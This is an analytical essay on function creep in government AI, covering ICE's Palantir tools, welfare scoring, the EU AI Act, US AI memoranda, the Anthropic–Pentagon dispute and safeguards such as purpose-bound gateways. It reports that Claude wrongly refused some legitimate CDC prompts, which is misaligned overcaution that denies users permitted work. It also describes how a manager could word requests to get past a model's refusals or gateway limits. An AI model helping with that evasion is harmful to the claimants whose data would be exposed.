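A welfare office can't investigate every claim, so it may use software to score claims and send the highest-scoring ones to an investigator. Suppose an office pays 100,000 families and 2,000 of the payments are wrong. The software flags 5,000 families, including 1,000 of the wrong payments. Picking 5,000 families at random would find about 100. But four out of five flagged families were paid correctly, and how much they suffer depends on whether the office telephones them or stops their payments.

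The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the system's use of applicants' nationality (Dutch or non-Dutch) as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had a legitimate reason to hold some of this information, because a foreign parent's entitlement depends on residence status. It then reused the information to judge who was likely to cheat. It stopped using nationality for scoring in October 2018, but by then it had wrongly pursued many thousands of parents, often for large repayments. Strict recovery rules and a separate anti-fraud campaign also caused much of the harm.

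Leaving a sensitive characteristic out of a score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kornweitz discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that predicted how much care American patients would need. The software did not use race, but it used past health costs as a substitute for health needs. Because the health system spends less on black patients, the software rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Records of what patients paid are a poor guide to how ill they are. Kenya's refugee records misled officials in a similar way.

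### General-purpose models and agents

Unlike ELITE or a benefit score, a general-purpose language model does not have even a nominal task, and DHS already uses such models for quite different jobs. According to FedScoop, ICE sorts incoming tips with commercial language models not trained on its data. Its programmers use AI assistants to fix code and query databases. In January 2026, ICE also began screening job applicants' résumés with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier.

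ICE started using the résumé tool before finishing the testing and the impact assessment. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener sent recruits to ICE offices without training, though FedScoop could not establish whether it was the same tool.

Some agencies are going further and trying AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As of May 2026, the State Department was testing agents in isolated environments, where they sorted through malicious software. NASA was using them to prepare recommendations on whether a mission was ready to fly. But ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said his agency used few such features and was "not planning on it". The FBI's chief AI officer wanted suppliers to be more open about how their agents worked.

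### Joining records without a common number

Separate identity numbers for each office, as in Austria, do not stop software from matching people by name, date of birth and address.

Take a list of 20 million people and a name shared by one person in 10,000. About 2,000 people on the list have that name. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, or roughly 25,600 days, the expected number of strangers who share both the name and a particular birth date is

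20,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 25,600 ≈ 0.08

A name and a birth date are usually enough to find the right record. But if one person in 500 has the same name, about 1.6 strangers on average will share both the name and the birth date, and the software needs an address or another detail to tell them apart. People from communities where a few surnames are very common therefore face a higher risk of a mix-up.

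Statistical matching of this kind is decades old. Language models add the ability to extract names and addresses from records that were never in a table, such as a scanned warrant or an officer's notes. ICE has planned a store, nicknamed the "Icehouse", that would hold ordinary case records together with videos and scanned documents, according to Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone*. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also wants to add commercial data from LexisNexis, a company that sells personal data to police forces.

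Palantir denies that it is building a "master database" for ICE. EFF replies that it never made that accusation, and that an agent who can search many databases through one screen may not notice the difference. EFF has the stronger argument about function creep, because keeping databases separate, which reassured the majority in the Aadhaar case, offers little protection if one query can reach them all.

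Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign that ICE had followed the US rules on computer matching when it used ELITE. They found no written agreement between the agencies, and no indication that ICE had notified the people it matched or let them check the data. But they concede that the public evidence doesn't show whether ELITE is legally a "matching program".

### Inferring facts that nobody collected

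A rule against collecting a fact offers little protection if software can infer that fact from other records. For example, ELITE's confidence score estimates how likely someone is to be at home at a given address. No office records that likelihood, but software can derive it by combining addresses from several agencies. Counting the people on ELITE's map then gives the number of possible targets in a neighbourhood, which is also new information.

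Combining records can also suggest how someone lives. According to Biometric Update, ICE agents using Palantir tools can compare travel histories with academic records, which could bring large numbers of foreign students under extra scrutiny. A student who crossed the border in term time might have stopped attending classes, or might have gone to a funeral.

These inferences are harder to correct than a wrong birth date, because a person has no certificate to show that a score is wrong. ICE has not published the accuracy of ELITE's address scores, so officers have no good public basis for deciding how much weight to give a high score. By contrast, NIST tests face recognition algorithms and publishes their error rates.

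### A new use by instruction

Turning a database built for one-to-one checks into one that police can search takes new software, but to repurpose a language model, a supervisor may only have to rewrite a sentence in its instructions. Suppose ICE's tip-sorting model is instructed to rank threats of violence first. Someone could tell it to also list every tip that mentions a person filming an arrest. The model, the contract and the stored tips would stay the same, and the inventory entry could still accurately describe the model as a tool for processing tips.

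Ordinary settings can have a similar effect. EFF reports that a leaked guide to ELITE includes instructions for operators to switch off filters and "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". The tool could match Palantir's description of a search for particular people when the filters are on, but it is much closer to the description in the Oregon testimony when they are off.

Older methods of expansion left more of a trail than these do. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* describes ICE paying for changes to an existing search tool so that it could perform "complete target analysis of known populations". The purchase produced a contract record, which is how reporters found it. Changing an AI system's instructions might leave only a log entry that outsiders never see.

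However, an instruction can't give a model access to records it isn't connected to. A tip-sorting model with no connection to Medicaid can't look up someone's clinic, even if an official tells it to. How easily officials can reuse data therefore depends mostly on what they have already connected to the model.

### Old software as an accidental barrier

Many government databases are hard to combine because they are old. One might store a birth date as six digits and another as text, and the people who understood the code may have retired. This unintentionally gave some privacy protection, because an official who wanted to compare two registers had to find money for programmers and wait for them to do the work.

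AI that reads old code and writes the connecting program removes much of that cost. ICE's inventory entries already include coding assistants that query databases, although its technology chief has ruled out much use of agents for now. ICE does not need agents to connect its systems, because it can pay Palantir to do it. Cheap coding agents would matter more to a county or a small ministry that could never afford such a contract.

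The effect of cheaper programming depends on what was keeping the records apart. An AI agent could write software to collect Germany's scattered passport photographs far more cheaply than a team of programmers, but the law would still forbid a national database. If records were separate only because combining them was inconvenient, cheaper programming could remove that obstacle completely.

### Kornweitz's argument

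Kornweitz calls function creep the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems because nothing in a machine-learning model restricts it to one purpose. A model that recognises tents in satellite pictures can be used to estimate how many people live in a refugee camp, or for something else, so its function depends on who uses it and for what. Definitions of function creep as a departure from a system's proper function assume that somebody set that function and could keep control of it.

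On this view, calling a new use "creep" can be misleading, because it implies that the original use was acceptable and only the deviation needs explaining. Kornweitz would rather ask who defined the purpose and whom that definition left unprotected. Repurposing can even help answer that question. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in a scoring system by using it in a way its makers had not intended.

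The argument fits general-purpose models better than it fits biometric databases. A model that can summarise a warrant or grade a résumé has no "proper activity", in Koops's phrase, to change, but each deployment of it does. For example, ICE told the public that ELITE standardises addresses, and people can compare that stated purpose with ELITE's use in the sweeps. Koops's definition therefore still works if we apply it to the deployment rather than the model.

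Kornweitz also overstates the case if "normal" means that nothing can stop function creep. Any matching software could have searched Finland's passport records, yet a parliamentary committee denied the police access. Building a system for reuse makes new uses easier and more likely, but officials still have to want them and someone has to grant access to the data.

### Where the comparison with biometrics fails

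AI systems are in one respect easier to put right than biometric systems, because a government can replace a model but not a person's fingerprint. ICE replaced its in-house targeting system with Palantir's after, in Elliston's words, it "had just lost the trust" of 20,000 people in the field. If a score turns out to be biased, an office can switch it off the same day. An Afghan soldier whose iris scan fell into the wrong hands couldn't replace the iris.

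The conclusions that officials store are harder to replace. In a Maine lawsuit, *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that an ICE agent made an entry in an investigative database about Carlyn Williams, who had been observing immigration arrests, and that the entry has already led border officers to detain Williams and her spouse, Xenia Pantos. *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that federal officials deny keeping a database that tracks citizens but acknowledge collecting information on some protesters. The plaintiffs attribute the entry to a person, but agencies would share a label written by a model in the same way, and the label would remain after the agency had replaced the model.

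People also do not enrol in an AI model as they do in a biometric system, which usually requires them to stand in front of a camera or put a finger on a scanner. Enrolment gives them a chance to ask questions or refuse, and some Dutch citizens did refuse. Voters in the six states whose data ICE passed to Palantir had no such chance. Asking for personal data to be deleted from the model would not help much either, because ICE's tip-sorting models were not trained on agency data. The relevant records are in the databases connected to the model, and people joined many of those databases for some other reason.

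The third difference is that, with AI, a company may run the software and keep changing it. States have bought biometric equipment from companies for decades, but they mostly kept the database and decided when to search it. Elliston said that ICE's contract includes whatever Palantir adds as its system grows. This is convenient for ICE, but a new function can arrive as an update before anyone in government has asked for it.

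It is not entirely clear who handles the data. Palantir says it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data in it. Knutson points out that ICE's report described voter data as waiting for "Palantir entry", which suggests that the company's staff would load it, but the phrase could also mean entry into a Palantir product.

DHS often relies on outside suppliers for its AI. It developed only 5% of the AI uses in its 2024 inventory entirely in-house, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Only 16% of the contracted uses came with information on how well the model performed. An agency that lacks this information will struggle to notice when an update makes a tool worse or changes what it does.

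Dependence on one supplier also weakens the point about replacing models. ICE's contract for ImmigrationOS, a Palantir platform for tracking immigrants through to deportation, runs until September 2027 (Hubbard, 2025, *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System*). ICE awarded the contract without competition, partly because it considered Palantir the only company able to deliver in time. In October 2026, it cancelled a competition for a system that tracks visa screening and moved that work to Palantir too (Tang, 2026, *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*). Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues acknowledge that urgency and compatibility with existing systems can justify such awards, but object that if past purchases make one company the only practical choice, the same justification will be available every time.

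A supplier can also refuse to work with an agency, which is why EFF has pressed Palantir to end its ICE contract. Palantir has shown no sign of doing so. By refusing, a company could stop a use that no court had forbidden, but it could also cut off a benefits office that depended on its model in the same way.

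## Applying the limits to AI in government

Each limit on biometric databases has a counterpart for AI systems. But many were not yet in force in December 2026, and some exempt the agencies most likely to find new uses for old records.

### The EU's ban on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties for systems it classes as "high-risk", and leaves most others largely alone. The high-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets public benefits, as well as many police, migration and border systems.

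One of the bans covers police use of live face recognition in public places, where cameras compare people with a watchlist as they walk past. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused.

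This is close to what Finland's constitutional committee demanded for passport records, and stricter than Eurodac's rules on police requests. But the ban covers only live use. Police may still search recorded video, which the Act treats as high-risk. The preamble also preserves ordinary identity checks, in which officers may use a database to identify someone in front of them who cannot or will not say who they are. A European version of Mobile Fortify, the American street-scanning app, could therefore fall largely outside the ban.

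### Which duties apply in December 2026

EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the one on live police face recognition | February 2025 |
| Duties on companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2025 |
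| Most other rules, including transparency | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems such as benefits, policing and migration, including duties on changes of purpose and rights assessments | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a postponement does not change those demands.

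The delay also leaves people subject to these systems with less protection, because it postpones the duties that deal most directly with function creep. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most systems already in service would have to comply only if their design changed significantly, and those meant for public authorities had until August 2030. A ministry therefore has a reason to install a system early. Until the postponed duties take effect, the main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation, whose rules on purpose limitation and impact assessments already apply.

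### When an AI system gets a new purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act is the closest thing to a purpose limitation written specifically for AI. An organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A ministry might, for example, buy a general-purpose assistant to summarise letters and later use it to rank benefit claimants. From December 2027, the ministry would have to manage the risks, document and test the system, and show that it meets the Act's requirements, as if it had built the system.

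The duty depends on what an organisation does with the model, so it can apply even though a general-purpose model has no particular function. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions and sales material. If a company sells a tool for "public administration", almost no government use would count as a change of purpose.

It is also uncertain how Article 25 would treat a high-risk system that moves to another high-risk use, such as from benefits to immigration. Changing the purpose for which the provider assessed the system counts as a substantial modification, which would make the office a provider. But a supervisor might change the purpose by typing a sentence into the model's instructions, and that may not look like a modification of the system.

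The Act also exempts software that performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a similar argument when it described ELITE, ICE's tool for finding people to deport, as software that standardises addresses. Even where Article 25 applies, it makes a new use more burdensome but doesn't forbid it.

### Rights assessments and registration

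Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on people's rights before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment must cover how and how often the body will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must update the assessment if any of this changes, so the assessment should also cover later uses.

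The public body sends the results of its assessment to a supervisory authority but can go ahead without its approval. Kenya's requirement had an effect because a court enforced it. A European office that writes a poor assessment would probably face no consequences unless someone complained or sued.

Public bodies must also register their high-risk systems in an EU database that is mostly open to the public, but police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The American inventory is more open in this respect, since it lists ELITE by name. But DHS describes the tool in modest terms, and readers learn little from the public entry about how agents use it.

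### US federal rules on using and buying AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued the American rules in two memoranda, one on using AI (M-25-21) and another on buying it (M-25-22).

Under the first, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train its staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

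Agencies mostly apply these rules to themselves. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum is internal policy, the kind of limit that was least effective in the biometric cases, and a president can replace it without congressional approval. It exempts national security systems and does not bind the states and counties that handle most welfare claims.

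Under the purchasing memorandum, agencies should avoid depending on a single supplier and stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. They should also get notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Such notice would help with products like Palantir's, which can gain new functions through an update. But the memorandum applies only to new and renewed contracts, so older ones can run for years on their original terms.

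By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth's order led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over whether a supplier may set narrower limits than the law does.

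### Anthropic and the defence department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their contract terms allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

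Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also told the department that AI allows new ways of monitoring Americans that current laws were not designed for. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that elected leaders and the military must decide how to use their tools, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Officials also feared that a company with such objections might make its software fail at a critical moment. They cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic said that it had not objected to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer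 (2026) makes a similar case. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

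The San Francisco court blocked the measures in March in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in September. The table draws on the August order, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and two case histories, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for San Francisco and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for Washington.

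| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | A 2018 act on supply chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential |
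| Result | Court set aside the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |
| Status | Appeals court case still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws define risk differently, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with the other court's reading of the narrower definition. But the rulings conflict on whether the government was retaliating. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought the 2018 act covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

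Anthropic remains shut out of defence work, but other agencies may use its products. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

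### How much a supplier's limit can do

The San Francisco court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms on the department. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

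A supplier has more influence through training. The Washington judges relied on this, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department cannot keep using an old model for ever. Training can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

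A government can also change supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other companies had never raised such concerns. If a competitor will supply what one company refuses, the refusal only delays the new use. Refusing can be expensive too. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

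The less the law already limits surveillance, the more protection is lost when a contract permits "any lawful use". The Privacy Act did little to stop DHS from turning SAVE into a voter check, which supports the view that existing statutes can be too weak. That does not show that a company should set the missing limits, since voters cannot remove its managers and it can change its terms at any time.

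### A benefits agent and an immigration list

The technical measures are easiest to compare in an example. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI agent to check claims from 300,000 people, at 1,500 a day. Eligibility depends partly on residence status, so the agent can read the identity register, which holds addresses, photographs and permit dates. One morning the immigration agency calls, and a manager types a new instruction telling the agent to list every claimant whose permit has expired, with their address and next appointment. An unrestricted agent might produce the list within a few hours.

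The office could have limited the agent to a yes-or-no result from the register on whether a person's status qualifies them for the benefit, rather than letting it open the whole record. The agent would then never see a permit date. But the manager could still ask for a list of everyone who got a "no". If that were 2% of claimants, the list would have 6,000 names, including people with valid permits of the wrong type. So the office would also have to delete the results once the time for appeals had passed.

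Access tied to a stated purpose puts a separate program, a gateway, between the agent and the register:

1. A person files a claim, and the claims system opens a numbered case.
2. The agent sends the gateway the case number and the purpose, "benefit check".
3. The gateway confirms that the case is open and issues a pass for that person's record, valid for an hour.
4. The register releases only the details that a benefit check needs.

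The manager's instruction now fails because no open case covers 300,000 people. The gateway has to be separate from the model because a supervisor who can rewrite the model's instructions could delete a rule written there.

A patient manager could tell the agent to note the details from each ordinary case. At 1,500 cases a day, the agent would cover all 300,000 claimants in 200 working days if each person's claim came up once. Wiping the agent's notes after every case would prevent this. A 90-day limit would be much weaker, because the notes would by then cover about 64 working days, or 96,000 people. The manager could also invent cases, or make a series of requests that each look normal, as the French police did with their letterbox names.

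With separate deployments, the welfare office and the immigration agency would each run their own copy of the model, with separate passwords and storage. This would stop the immigration agency's AI from querying the benefits agent directly, but the manager could still email a file. Anthropic's government models are separate from its commercial ones, but they are divided by customer rather than by purpose.

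A log could record every instruction, query and refusal, with a copy going to an auditor who doesn't answer to the office. The auditor could easily spot a refused request for 300,000 records, but would find it harder to spot notes the agent had gathered one case at a time, unless the log also included the manager's instructions. If the auditor reads the log only once a month, the immigration agency could make its arrests before the auditor sees the entries.

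An expiry date would end the agent's access to the register after, say, two years unless an outside body renewed it. Officials would have to justify continued access, but the expiry date would not affect a request made in the first week. Renewal may also become routine once claimants depend on the system, as Kenyans came to depend on their new identity card.

All these measures depend on who controls them. If the manager's own department runs the gateway, it can add "immigration enforcement" to the list of purposes in an afternoon. Whether it may do so is a legal question, and the legal and contractual limits vary a good deal:

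| Limit | Effect on the manager's request | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Office needs a legal basis for the new use | Parliament can pass a law that provides one |
| AI Act, change of purpose (from December 2027) | Office may have to meet a provider's duties | One instruction may not count as a modification |
| AI Act, rights assessment (from December 2027) | Office must update its assessment | Nobody has to approve the update |
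| US Privacy Act | Very little | It binds federal agencies and protects only citizens and permanent residents |
| US memorandum on AI use | None on a state or county office | The immigration agency classifies its own uses |
| Supplier's usage terms | Breach of contract, if the terms ban this use | The supplier may never find out |
| Model trained to refuse | Agent may decline | Manager can ask for "claims due for a status check" |

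The American rows are the weakest, partly because the Privacy Act would not protect most people on the list. A statute requiring welfare offices to report people with expired permits would override nearly everything above. The office could then hand over only the data it still held, which is another reason to collect and keep less.

These limits need not prevent immigration enforcement. If an agency is looking for one named person and a judge approves the request, the gateway can open that person's record and log the reason. This would be slower than asking for a complete list, and the agency would have to know whom it was looking for.

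### Manual fallback and staged rollout

A strict gateway can also block people who should get help. If a clerk mistypes a case number, the agent can't open the record, and a genuine claimant may go unpaid. Ration-card holders in Jharkhand similarly lost food when their cards had no linked Aadhaar number.

A manual fallback lets someone at the counter approve a payment without the AI agent. That person needs the authority and information to decide, and some protection from blame for an honest mistake. The US memorandum requires human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact systems, but an appeal usually comes after payments have stopped. A fallback also becomes less effective if the office cuts the staff who know how to assess a claim. The office should therefore count how often staff use it, though a count of zero could mean either that the agent never fails or that staff are afraid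 to overrule it.

In a staged rollout, the government introduces the agent in some offices first, ideally chosen at random, and compares what claimants receive there with what claimants receive at other offices. Suppose 5% of eligible people normally miss a payment, and the government wants to know if the agent raises this to 7%. It would need to survey about 2,200 eligible people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It would need to survey more if people at the same office tend to have similar experiences.

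That sample could still miss harm to a small group. If 5% of claimants have no properly linked record, a survey of 2,200 would include only about 110 of them. Reaching 2,200 of them by random sampling would take about 44,000 interviews, so the government should sample this group separately. Ministers who have announced a launch date will find reasons to continue, so the government should also decide in advance how large a rise in missed payments would halt the rollout.

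Each new version of the model needs a fresh check. Before approving each new Claude model, the defence department and its cloud providers compare the model's answers with earlier results and human responses. A welfare office could run similar tests, but they would not show whether claimants were still getting their money.
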